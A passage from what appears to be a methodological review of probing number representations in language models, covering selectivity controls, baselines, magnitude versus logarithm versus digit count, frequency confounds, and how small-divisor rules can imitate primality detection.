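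A probe can be selective for a property when the representation encodes only a correlated one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far when it interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Suppose the vectors encode only whether a number is even, and the property is divisibility by 2 or 3. A probe that answers "yes" for even numbers is right 83% of the time, while its expected accuracy on random labels with the same frequencies is at most 67%. Its selectivity of about 17 points comes entirely from evenness.

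More specific controls can narrow this gap. For parity, a researcher could assign random labels to the ten possible last digits instead of to the integers, so that numbers ending in 0, 3, 4, 7 or 8, for example, count as "yes". A probe can learn this rule and apply it to new integers. If it learns the rule as well as it learns parity, the vectors contain the last digit, and the probe provides no evidence that they represent parity separately.

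*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a related control for word categories. It shuffles labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and vector norm, and trains another probe on those quantities alone.

A probe may also compute the property itself from other information in the vector. This possibility arose when Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes to predict the first digit of a three-digit sum from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. They used 560 additions for training, fewer than the 2,304 coordinates in each activation vector, and 240 others for testing. In late layers, their better probes found the correct digit more than 90% of the time, even though the model got many of the sums wrong.

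To check whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues decoded the digits of the two numbers from layer 5, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. Probes could not predict the sum well until much deeper in the model, although they should have succeeded at layer 5 if they were adding the digits. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because layer 5 may represent the digits in a form that probes can read easily but have trouble adding. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

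### Baselines for rare properties

Of the integers from 1001 to 2000, 135 are prime, so a probe that always answers "not prime" is right 86.5% of the time. Any accuracy for primality has to be compared with this majority-class baseline. Cohen's kappa builds the comparison into the score:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here p_o is the probe's accuracy, and p_e is the accuracy we would expect if it gave each answer as often as it does now, but independently of the labels. Always answering "not prime" gives κ = 0. Fu and colleagues report κ = 0.85 for predicting the last digit from the embeddings of a transformer they trained. The ten digits are equally common, so p_e = 0.1 and the accuracy is 86.5%.

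Kappa corrects only for how common the answers are. For the numbers from 1001 to 2000, answering "prime" for every odd number and "not prime" for every even number gives κ = 0.27, although the accuracy of 63.5% is far below the baseline. A positive kappa for primality may therefore come from parity alone.

### Ryskina and Knight's integer embeddings

In 2021, Ryskina and Knight were careful about several of these problems when they compared embeddings trained on integer sequences with embeddings trained on English text. They used three methods for the sequences: an LSTM, an older type of language model; LSA, which compresses a table of how often each integer occurs in each sequence; and FastText, which learns vectors from neighbouring words and can also learn vectors for strings of digits.

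They fitted logistic probes on the integers from 1 to 1000 and tested them on 1001 to 2000. Each cell of the next table gives the test accuracy of the best single coordinate, chosen by its accuracy on the training range, followed by the test accuracy of the whole vector.

| Embeddings | Even | Prime | Divisible by 3 | Divisible by 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
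| Sequences, LSTM | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.95 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.81 |
| Sequences, LSA | 0.80 / 0.62 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Sequences, FastText with digit strings | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.69 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 1.00 |
| Sequences, FastText without digit strings | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.98 | 0.77 / 0.98 |
| English, GloVe | 0.51 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.67 / 0.47 | 0.75 / 0.71 |
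| English, SkipGram | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| English, FastText | 0.51 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.75 / 0.76 |

Ryskina and Knight illustrated their "evenness neuron", element 156 of the LSTM embeddings, on the integers up to 50. On the held-out range, the best single coordinate of the same embeddings was right 69% of the time. They don't identify that coordinate, but it is either element 156 or one that did at least as well on the training range. (The main text says the LSTM vectors have 100 coordinates, which can't be right if there is an element 156. The appendix gives a hidden size of 200.) An accuracy of 69% is still about 12 standard deviations above guessing, so the signal is real, but it is much weaker than it looks on the first 50 integers.

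No single coordinate beat the baseline for primality. This negative result is weak because a logistic probe predicts "prime" only when the estimated probability is above one half. Only a third of the odd numbers up to 1000 are prime, so a probe on a coordinate that perfectly encoded parity would still predict "not prime" for every integer.

The whole vectors did much better, with an accuracy of 0.95 for the LSTM and 1.00 for both versions of FastText. Overfitting is unlikely to explain these results, since the probes never saw the labels for 1001 to 2000. However, the embeddings had been trained on sequences that include integers in this range. Many sequences in the encyclopedia consist only of primes, so a vector can reflect that 1009 often appears alongside other primes even if the model cannot determine whether a new number is prime.

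An experiment with nearest neighbours supports this interpretation. Given 5, 13 and 29, the sequence-trained FastText embeddings returned 19, 7, 17, 3, 9 and 23. Given 73, 97 and 83, they returned five primes and 77. The only non-primes, 9 and 77, are odd and close in size to the numbers given. The vectors trained on English mostly returned numbers of similar size, whether prime or not.

Scores on the held-out range also showed overfitting. GloVe's whole vector scored 0.47 for divisibility by 3, well below the 0.67 from always answering "no". With LSA, a single coordinate predicted evenness better than the whole vector.

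Ryskina and Knight fitted regressions for an integer's value and number of digits on the integers from 1 to 2000, then scored them on the same integers. R² reached 1.00 for value and 0.99 for number of digits. Fitting noise can't explain such high scores, because 300 coordinates would on average explain only 15% of the variation in 2,000 random values. Smoothness might explain them, since a few hundred slowly varying features can be combined into almost any slowly rising curve. A test on a held-out range would have helped to show whether the relation extends to other integers.

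### From a probe back to individual neurons

A working probe can give large weights to neurons that don't represent the property, so the largest weights don't reliably identify the neurons that do. Suppose neuron A contains a parity signal plus slow drift, and neuron B contains only the same drift. A probe that subtracts B from A recovers parity exactly, with weights of equal size on the two neurons. Ranking neurons by weight size therefore places B level with A, although B is unrelated to parity.

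Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways of ranking neurons for grammatical attributes such as tense and gender, in layers of a multilingual BERT with 768 neurons each. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second added neurons one at a time according to how much they improved a probe that assumes normally distributed activations. The third used no probe and ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between classes.

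They then trained both kinds of probe on the top neurons from each ranking, from the same ranking reversed, and from a random order. In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, the original rankings beat the random order, which beat the reversed rankings. In the others, one probe could do better with random or even reversed neurons than the other did with the neurons it ranked highest. A good score for the top ten neurons may therefore reflect the probe rather than the ranking, so a fair comparison of rankings has to use the same probe throughout. The ranking by averages usually came second or third in these tests, but it was the best at finding neurons that the model uses.

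Researchers can also limit a probe to a few features from the start. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects the sparse-autoencoder latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects 1, 20 or 100 latents by mutual information and compares the results with those from 20 latents chosen at random.

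This limit greatly reduces the risk described by Cover's formula. There are about 2^242 ways to choose 20 of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons, and a probe on any 20 can fit about 2^139 labellings of 1,000 integers. All the 20-neuron probes together can therefore fit at most about 2^381 of the 2^1000 possible labellings, so a perfect fit to coin-flip labels is practically impossible. With 100 neurons, the same calculation gives a bound above 2^1000, which doesn't rule out a perfect fit.

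A selected set of features can still overfit the training integers, for the same reason that the winning neuron's correlation is too large. The selection must therefore use only the training data. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) follows this rule when it tests the best one and the best five features.

A probe that uses only a few features can miss information spread over many. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) measured this on artificial activations with known underlying features. Linear probes on the whole vector detected the features with an average F1 score of 0.974 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms), compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. In a model of neutrino detections, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) found that all 256 coordinates together predicted errors in the reconstructed direction well, but no single latent passed its validation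 tests.

A probe on several latents can still do worse than a probe on the whole vector. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) improved on existing autoencoders in one standard set of probing tasks, but only marginally on a broader collection of 113 datasets, where earlier work had also found little advantage in using latents. The whole vector may encode primality even if no latent or small group of latents predicts it.

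## Logarithms, magnitude, digit count and frequency

A search for a magnitude feature nearly always succeeds, because almost everything a model could record about a number is related to the number's size. On the integers from 1 to 1,000, a feature that only counts digits correlates with log n at 0.80, and a feature equal to n does so at 0.87. A search of GPT-2 Small requires a correlation of only 0.15. The null hypothesis of zero correlation is therefore false from the start, so the researcher learns very little from a tiny p-value and has to find out which size-related quantity the feature follows.

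One of them is frequency in text. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about six million integers between 1 and 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. The number of occurrences fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.77), so

$$\log(\text{count}) \approx c - 0.77\,\log n.$$

If this held exactly, log frequency and log n would be the same variable up to sign and scale, and no statistical control could separate them. They can be separated only using numbers that depart from the formula, such as round numbers and recent years, which are more common than the formula predicts.

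A number's digits also correlate with its size. Levy and Geva (2025) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent the digits of a number. Such a model could easily appear to represent magnitude, because the first digit alone accounts for about 98% of the variation in log n from 100 to 999.

### Choosing the numbers

The choice of numbers determines which of these quantities a test can separate.

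| Numbers tested | Correlation of n with log n | Correlation of log n with digit count |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every integer from 1 to 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Every integer from 100 to 999 | 0.96 | digit count is constant |
| Every integer from 1500 to 2000 | 0.999 | digit count is constant |
| 1 to 1,000,000, evenly spaced on a log scale | 0.61 | 0.99 |

No single row separates all of these properties. A wide, logarithmically spaced sample distinguishes n from log n, but digit count is then almost perfectly correlated with log n. Using only three-digit numbers holds digit count constant but makes n and log n strongly correlated. Claiming that a feature is logarithmic therefore requires at least two sets of numbers, one to test log n against n and one to test it against digit count.

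It also helps to test individual numbers for which competing explanations predict different results. Marjieh and colleagues built triplets such as 331, 231 and 357. Changing one digit turns 331 into 231, but 357 is much closer to 331 in size. They asked models which of two test tubes had a concentration more similar to a target. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the similar digits in 37% of cases with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers, while GPT-4o did so in fewer than 1% of cases at either length. The same triplets can test a feature. If it tracks magnitude, its value at 331 should be closer to its value at 357 than to its value at 231.

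### Partial correlation

The partial correlation measures how well a feature x and a property y agree after one removes from both the part that a straight line in a third quantity z can predict:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose a feature correlates with log n at 0.90 and with n at 0.80 on the integers from 1 to 1,000. Controlling for n, its partial correlation with log n is

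$$\frac{0.90-0.80\times0.873}{\sqrt{(1-0.80^2)(1-0.873^2)}} \approx 0.69.$$

Controlling for log n, its partial correlation with n is only 0.07. The logarithm is clearly the better of the two descriptions.

A feature that correlates with log n after controlling for n is not necessarily logarithmic. The control removes only the linear effect of n, since log n could not vary if n were actually held fixed. A feature equal to √n has a partial correlation of 0.95 with log n after controlling for n, and 0.98 with n after controlling for log n. Someone who ran only the first test would report a logarithmic feature. Including the square root among the candidates, or plotting the feature against n, would expose the mistake.

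Near-collinearity, in which two predictors are almost straight-line functions of each other, multiplies the standard error of each predictor's regression coefficient by 1/√(1 − r²), where r is their correlation. For n and log n, the factor is about 2 on the integers from 1 to 1,000, 3.7 on 100 to 999, and 27 on 1,500 to 2,000. For three-digit numbers, this reduces precision as much as discarding 13 of every 14 integers, in addition to the loss from similar neighbours. A partial correlation near zero may therefore mean only that the range was too narrow to separate the two predictors.

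Partial correlation can also fail because the confounder is measured badly. Take a feature that depends only on how rare each number was in the model's training text. Say that the feature correlates with this rarity at 0.90, and that log n does too. The feature and log n then correlate at 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and controlling for rarity should reduce this to zero. But researchers often have to count numbers in some other collection of text. If the rarity they measure correlates with the true one at 0.89, the calculation gives

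$$\frac{0.81-0.81\times0.8}{1-0.81\times0.8} \approx 0.46,$$

where 0.8 is the square of 0.89. The feature seems to respond to magnitude beyond what frequency explains, although it doesn't. As with any confounded match, testing more integers does not help.

### Matching across a digit boundary

Matching avoids the straight-line assumption by comparing numbers that are nearly equal in one quantity but differ in another. A researcher testing for digit count can compare 90–99 with 100–109. Measured in standard deviations over the integers from 1 to 1,000, a logarithmic feature changes by about 0.1 between these ranges, and a digit counter changes by 2.9.

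The jump from 99 to 100 has to be compared with jumps elsewhere, because the first digit also changes from 9 to 1. If the feature jumps just as much from 199 to 200, it is responding to the digits themselves rather than how many there are. Comparing boundaries also helps separate digit count from token count. In Llama 3, 99 and 100 are each a single token, so going from one to the other adds a digit but no token. Going from 999 to 1000 adds both, and going from 9999 to 10000 adds only a digit.

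If the bands are wide, a difference in magnitude could be mistaken for an effect of digit count. A purely logarithmic feature, for example, differs by about half a standard deviation between 50–99 and 100–149. Narrow bands contain few numbers, so the researcher may need to pool data from several boundaries. If the frequency counts are inaccurate, matching on frequency has the same weakness as partial correlation. Matching cannot separate n from log n, because fixing n also fixes log n.

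### Rival curves on a held-out range

The curves for n and log n differ only in shape, and the difference is clearest outside the range used for fitting. Suppose a feature equals the natural logarithm of n. A straight line fitted to it on the integers from 100 to 500 explains 96% of the variation there, so with a little noise the line would look adequate. From 501 to 1,000, however, the line's typical error is 0.76, more than the feature's entire rise of 0.69 over that range. A logarithmic curve with the same number of fitted constants still fits there.

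A researcher can fit each candidate model on one range of numbers, fix its constants, and compare the errors on a second range. The candidates should include n, log n, √n, digit count, and digit count combined with the first digit. The last matters because it can approximate a logarithm almost perfectly. Testing on numbers that share a length and a first digit, such as 500 to 599, shows whether the feature encodes anything beyond those two properties.

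The curve with the smallest error on the held-out range may still predict it badly, so beating the other curves isn't enough by itself. Slow drift can also favour the wrong curve, since a feature that happens to level off above 500 will look more logarithmic than linear. Repeating the comparison with several held-out ranges makes this mistake less likely.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance partitioning asks how much each predictor adds to the others. For Marjieh and colleagues' similarity judgements, the shares follow by subtraction from the earlier figures for the logarithmic distance (60.8%), the digit-edit distance (21.4%) and both together (72.6%):

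| Share of the variation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Only the logarithmic distance | 72.6 − 21.4 | 51.2% |
| Only the digit-edit distance | 72.6 − 60.8 | 11.8% |
| Either distance | 60.8 + 21.4 − 72.6 | 9.6% |
| Neither | 100 − 72.6 | 27.4% |

The data do not determine which distance should be credited with the 9.6% of variation that either can explain. When two predictors are nearly collinear, most of the variation they explain is shared, and both unique shares can be close to zero even if the predictors together explain nearly everything. Measurement error also affects how the explained variation is divided. The digit-edit distance treats 331 and 231 as just as similar as 331 and 332. If a model gives digit positions different weights, this distance measures string similarity only roughly, and some of the effect of string similarity may be attributed to the logarithmic distance.

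Papers also use two different measures under similar names. The unique share is a fraction of all the variation, while partial R² is a fraction of the variation that the other predictor leaves unexplained. For the digit-edit distance above, the unique share is 11.8%, but partial R² is 11.8 / (100 − 60.8), or 30%.

The share that each distance explains depends on how the prompt presents the numbers. When Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers as strings in programming notation, the logarithmic distance alone explained about 41% and the digit-edit distance alone about 31%. When they wrote them as integers, the figures were about 65% and 16%. Labelling the numbers as integers weakened the influence of spelling but did not remove it.

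The activations show the same mixture of logarithmic distance and edit distance. Marjieh and colleagues trained one probe on Llama 3.1 8B to predict the logarithmic distance between two numbers and another to predict the edit distance. The logarithmic probe's output correlated with logarithmic distance at 0.92 and with edit distance at 0.39. The edit-distance probe's output correlated with edit distance at 0.65 and with logarithmic distance at 0.53, so it is weak evidence for a separate spelling direction.

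### Linear or logarithmic?

Researchers disagree about whether language models represent numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies fitted different things.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 and Mistral models as they read addition problems. The target was log₂ n in every experiment, so "linearly" in the title means that a weighted sum of coordinates gives the logarithm. Along the probe's direction, 10 and 100 are as far apart as 100 and 1,000. Zhu and colleagues chose the logarithm for numerical stability, because their numbers had between two and ten digits. They did not compare it with a linear target, although Cacioli describes the study as finding that a linear target fits better.

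Zhu and colleagues' design also makes a high R² easy to reach. They used equally many numbers of each length, so digit count alone would explain about 99% of the variation in log₂ n. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe gave similar predictions for numbers of the same length, but by layer 10 its predictions were very close to the true values.

A control experiment shows more convincingly than R² that the activations contain more information about a number than its length. For each problem, Zhu and colleagues generated a random number with as many digits as the two numbers in the text, and trained probes to predict it. Knowing the digit count helps equally in predicting the random number and the real ones, but the probes predicted the real ones consistently better.

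No layer's probe came within 1% of the true number more than half the time. This limits what one can read with a single direction, but the model may encode numbers more accurately than that. Štefánik and colleagues found that judging how accurately a model encodes numbers requires accounting for the wave-like form of its number embeddings.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) studied how numbers are spaced in a model's activations. They took groups of numbers around powers of ten, such as 81–120 and 981–1020, and found each group's average position on the first principal component of the activations. They fitted the gaps between successive groups with αβ^i, where i is the group's index. β would be 10 on a linear scale, where each gap is ten times the previous one, and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where the gaps are equal.

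In five of the six models, the component put the numbers in nearly the right order, and β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33. In Llama 3.1 8B, the order was too poor for β to mean much. AlQuabeh and colleagues also used partial least squares, which finds a direction that varies with a target, in this case n itself. This gave values of β from 1.15 to nearly 15. The results differ partly because fitting a direction to n favours directions on which the numbers are spaced like n.

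The groups around powers of ten cannot separate magnitude from length. Each group's average digit count is about one higher than the previous group's, so a feature that only counts digits would also give β ≈ 1. AlQuabeh and colleagues checked for this with random letter strings matched in length to the tokenized numbers. In GPT-2 Large, the letter strings showed almost no order, with a rank correlation of 0.11. In Pythia 2.8B, however, their rank correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.94 for numbers, and β was nearly the same for both. Length may therefore account for much of the number line in Pythia, although the component explained about twice as much variation for numbers as for letters.

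Cacioli's study tested this more directly, and its hypotheses and criteria for success were preregistered, meaning they were published before data collection. It placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five carrier sentences and measured the distances between all 325 pairs of activation vectors, to test whether these distances more closely matched the differences between the numbers or between their logarithms.

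A logarithmic scale fit best at all 16 preregistered layers of both main models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At Llama's best layers, logarithmic differences explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, while linear differences explained 14–32%. The result also held for durations and lengths. Neighbouring layers of one model resemble each other, so the layers do not count as independent confirmations, but the gap is large. Because the study was preregistered, readers can also see that its two other main hypotheses, about the models' answers and about finer resolution for small numbers, did not meet their criteria across both models.

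| Study | What the method was fitted to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, probe | log₂ n | A direction predicts log₂ n well |
| AlQuabeh and colleagues, principal components | no target | Roughly logarithmic spacing, or more compressed |
| AlQuabeh and colleagues, partial least squares | n | Usually less compressed |
| Cacioli, distances | differences in n and in log n | Log n fits better at every main layer |

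These results are compatible because a probe shows that some direction predicts a quantity, while principal components and distances show what dominates the vectors. The same activations could contain a direction for log n and another for n, so a successful probe for one does not rule out the other.

Cacioli also ran a digit-boundary diagnostic, which found a clear effect of more than 0.8 standard deviations at most layers. In the variance partitioning, log-magnitude accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distance and digit count for 8–15%. The paper calls these figures partial R² in one place and shares of unique variance in another, but the figure for log-magnitude is much larger on either reading.

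However, spelling could contribute more than digit count. Of the 26 numbers, all but 15 and 150 are a single digit, alone or followed by zeros, so length and first digit completely identify the other 24. A model that represented only these two properties, each in order, could produce much the same distances, and the 8–15% does not measure that possibility. Numbers such as 299, 301 and 347 would have tested this better.

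### Changing the notation

Writing the same number in different notations helps separate magnitude from digit count. For example, 570 and 5.7 × 10² are equal but differ in length, digits and tokens. If a feature's activation is nearly the same for both forms across many such pairs, digit count cannot explain it.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict log₂ n from numerals in decimal and scientific notation. On synthetic questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, a single probe on Mistral 7B had a median relative error of about 2.3%. Guessing from digit count alone would give a median error of about 58%. Guessing from digit count and first digit, or from the exponent and first digit in scientific notation, would reduce this to about 5%. The probe did better than that, but two surface cues are enough for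 an accurate estimate of magnitude.

On numerals from scientific papers, the median error was 19% and the probe explained only 51% of the variation in log₂ n. The median does not show how large the errors were in the worse half of the predictions. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play many roles in papers and that a model may represent them in different subspaces. They also trained the probe on only 4,000 numerals, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of a Mistral activation.

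A probe trained on both notations can succeed without a common representation of magnitude, because it could add a direction that works for ordinary numerals to another that works for scientific notation. Training on one notation and testing on the other guards against this. The results of this test were much weaker, with probes explaining 56% of the variation in one notation and 34% in the other.

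This partial transfer is consistent with a partly shared representation, but it doesn't show how much is shared. Yuchi and colleagues point out that training on one notation leaves the probe underdetermined. Many directions predict magnitude equally well for ordinary numerals, and the one the probe learns may rely on cues that don't exist in scientific notation. A better design would train on both notations and test on a third, such as number words. Cacioli preregistered a test with number words but did not run it.

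In a similar test with units, Cacioli compared expressions such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" and found that the models' representations of equal durations in different units were less similar than those of different durations in the same unit. The logarithmic geometry for durations and lengths therefore doesn't represent magnitude independently of how the text expresses it. The models also performed at chance when comparing durations or lengths in mixed units, although they may simply have failed to convert the units.

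### Frequency and the neurons that use it

Cacioli tested the frequency explanation with 26 nouns whose probabilities in the model roughly matched those of the 26 numbers. If frequency alone arranged the numbers, it should also arrange the nouns. But the distances between nouns correlated at only 0.04 to 0.17 with differences in frequency rank, compared with 0.41 to 0.66 for differences in meaning. This makes a pure frequency effect less likely but doesn't rule it out, because nouns differ in meaning far more than numbers do, and those differences could hide an effect of frequency.

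Frequency may also have shaped the number line even if the features don't represent it. According to efficient coding theory, a system with limited capacity should represent common values more finely than rare ones. If it allocates space on the number line in proportion to how often numbers occur, frequencies that fall as 1/n produce a logarithmic scale. With Cacioli's exponent of 0.77, the position of n would be proportional to n^0.23, which is less compressed than a logarithm. The exponent that best fitted the models' distances was about 0.01, which makes the scale practically logarithmic. This exponent was the same in all three models for which Cacioli reports it, so the fitting procedure may have reached a lower limit.

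In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted the integers up to 10,000 in four training corpora and measured β in nine models trained on them. Models trained on corpora where large numbers were less rare had less compressed number lines. Efficient coding predicts this, but models trained on the same corpus share its frequencies, so there are only four independent values. Even if the four corpora ranked perfectly by frequency and compression, the two-sided p-value would be 2/24, or 0.08, and the corpora may differ in other ways that affect compression.

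In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M that raise or lower the score of every possible next token in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. This moves the model's prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies. The researchers also found that the model's predictions are closer to those frequencies when it is less certain.

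A search that judges neurons by the tokens they promote could easily mistake one of these neurons for a magnitude neuron. If number tokens follow the power law above, a neuron that promotes common tokens raises the score of "7" more than that of "70", and "70" more than "700". Its effects on number tokens would correlate almost perfectly with log n. Checking non-number tokens would reveal the mistake, because the neuron would also promote common words and punctuation.

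These neurons are not evidence that a model has features for how common an input number is. Stolfo and colleagues identified them by their effect on the output, and a neuron with this effect need not be more active after a common numeral than after a rare one. A researcher could test for a response to input frequency by comparing common and rare numerals of nearly the same size, such as 500 and 497. Both have three digits, and their logarithms differ by less than 0.01. Because 500 is also round, the comparison should include pairs in which the more common number is not round, such as a recent year and a nearby number that rarely appears in text.

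## Primality against parity, last digits and small divisors

Size is also a weak confounder for primality. Of the integers from 1 to 1,000, 168 are prime. The primes average 453 and the other 832 integers average 510, so a feature equal to n correlates with primality at −0.074 (p ≈ 0.02 in a single test). On the integers from 1 to 10,000, the correlation weakens to −0.043, but p falls to about 0.00002.

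Every prime above 2 is odd, and every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a feature can agree very well with primality while detecting only divisibility by small numbers such as 2 and 5.

### Rules that imitate primality

The simplest imitation is the rule "odd". These are the counts for the integers from 1 to 1,000:

| | Prime | Not prime |
|---|---:|---:|
| Odd | 167 | 333 |
| Even | 1 | 499 |

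For two yes/no columns, the correlation depends only on the four counts. If a, b, c and d are the counts read row by row, then

$$r = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{83{,}000}{186{,}933} \approx 0.44.$$

Stricter rules do better. The next table shows the same calculation for five of them and their accuracy as prime detectors on two ranges.

| Rule for "prime" | Integers up to 1,000 that pass | Primes among them | r | Accuracy, 1–1,000 | Accuracy, 1,001–2,000 |
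|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Odd | 500 | 167 | 0.44 | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 400 | 166 | 0.54 | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| No factor 2, 3 or 5 | 266 | 165 | 0.73 | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| No factor 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 228 | 164 | 0.80 | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| No prime factor up to 13 | 190 | 162 | 0.89 | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Never "prime" | 0 | 0 | – | 83.2% | 86.5% |

All five rules have correlations well above 0.22, the threshold for the search with 12 billion tests. They also pass a test on fresh integers from 1,001 to 2,000, where their correlations are between 0.40 and 0.81.

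Only the rules that check at least 2, 3 and 5 are more accurate than always answering "not prime". A linear probe can apply these rules if the model has a separate feature for each small divisor. The probe adds up the features for "divisible by 2", "divisible by 3" and so on, and outputs "prime" when the total is zero.

A model can support only the rules whose remainders it represents. Fu and colleagues could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from all eight pretrained models they probed. They could read remainders for 3, 7 and 9 no better than chance in the smaller models, but in DeepSeek-V3 they reached κ = 0.84 for 7 and 0.92 for 9. A search of a small model's features may therefore find only the first two rules, while a search of a large model's may also find the rule with a correlation of 0.80.

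The difference between 2 and 3 also appears in networks trained on divisibility alone. In *Classification of integers based on residue classes via modern deep learning algorithms* (2023), a convolutional network reached 92% accuracy for divisibility by 2 and a recurrent network reached 74%. For divisibility by 3, they scored 34% and 33%, about what guessing among three remainders would give.

Features that track small divisors can arise even in a model whose task doesn't require identifying primes. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) describes small transformers trained on arithmetic with remainders. After training on multiplication modulo 42, the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 41 clustered by their remainders modulo 2, 3 and 6, all divisors of 42. With the prime modulus 43, they did not cluster in this way. Of the numbers 0 to 41, 14 leave remainder 1 or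 5 when divided by 6, and 11 of those are prime. A feature in the first model that picked out these 14 numbers would correlate with primality at 0.73.

### Networks that learned small divisors

Several researchers have trained networks on number-theoretic labels and then worked out what the networks had learned. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to find the GCD of two integers up to a million. With numbers written in base 10, the best model was right on 84.7% of random pairs.

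Charton then tested the model on pairs in which each GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. It gave the right answer for only 13 of these GCDs, each the product of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 and 1, 5 or 25. For any other GCD, it answered with the largest of these products that divides it, so it answered 5 when the GCD was 15 and 1 when the GCD was 7. The model had learned little beyond divisibility by these products, which can be read from a number's last digits.

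The high score on random pairs follows from the frequencies of the answers. Two random integers have GCD k with probability 6/(π²k²), so the GCDs the model predicted correctly account for about 84% of pairs. In base 31, where the last digits show only divisibility by 31, accuracy was about 61%, the same as always answering 1. With base 1000 and much longer training, a model learned divisibility by 3, and its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs. A network that relies on a shortcut may therefore still learn more with further training.

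Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, tried to remove the easy shortcuts for predicting whether an integer is squarefree, meaning that no square above 1 divides it. A network that sees ordinary digits can reach about 96.7% accuracy by checking divisibility by 4, 9, 25 and so on. Lowry-Duda instead supplied only the remainders of each integer n after division by each of the first 100 primes, with n up to 10¹³. Telling whether 4 divides n from these remainders apparently requires reconstructing n.

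The transformer still reached 70.64% accuracy, compared with 60.79% for always answering "squarefree". Lowry-Duda first suspected that it was reconstructing n, but models trained to recover n, or even n mod 4, from the remainders failed. A model given only the remainders for the second hundred primes performed at chance, while one given only n mod 2 and n mod 3 reached 70.1%.

Parity explains nearly all of this. An even squarefree number is twice an odd squarefree number, so there are about half as many even ones as odd ones below any large limit. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, compared with 41% of even numbers. Answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even numbers is right about 70% of the time (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.59).

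Lee and Kim (2024) report in *Exploring Prime Number Classification* that their network recognises more than 99% of primes. They place each integer n in a cube of 150 × 150 × 150 cells, using n mod 150 as one of the three coordinates. Since 150 = 2 × 3 × 5², that coordinate alone shows whether n is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. They trained the network on integers up to one million and tested it on those from one million to three million. The last column gives the bare rule's results on the whole test range.

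| Measure | Network | No factor 2, 3 or 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of primes recognised | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| Share of non-primes recognised | 0.7904 | 0.7878 |
| Share of "prime" answers that are right | 0.2704 | 0.2593 |
| Accuracy | 0.8055 | 0.8025 |

The small differences probably come from the sample. Judging by the network's figures, 7.2% of the tested numbers were prime, compared with 6.9% in the whole range. With 7.2% primes, the rule would score 0.790, 0.271 and 0.806 on the last three rows. In a further test on numbers from four to six million, Lee and Kim report that 0.24 of the network's "prime" answers were right and that it recognised 0.78 of the non-primes. The corresponding figures for the rule are 0.243 and 0.784.

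Lee and Kim argue that their network does not sieve, that is, cross out the multiples of each prime in turn. It did as well when they left the integers below 10,000 out of training, and nearly as well when they trained it only on integers up to 100,000, none of which requires checking factors above 316. Both results count against a complete sieve, but we would also expect both from a sieve that stops at 5, because it needs no small primes in its training data and no large factors.

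The errors mostly fit this explanation. The network classified 71% of the products of two primes as prime, 30% of the products of three and 1.5% of the products of five. The rule produces a similar decline, because a number with more prime factors is more likely to have 2, 3 or 5 among them. The rule classifies only about 60% of the products of two primes as prime, though Lee and Kim's rates by number of factors add up to more errors than their overall figures allow.

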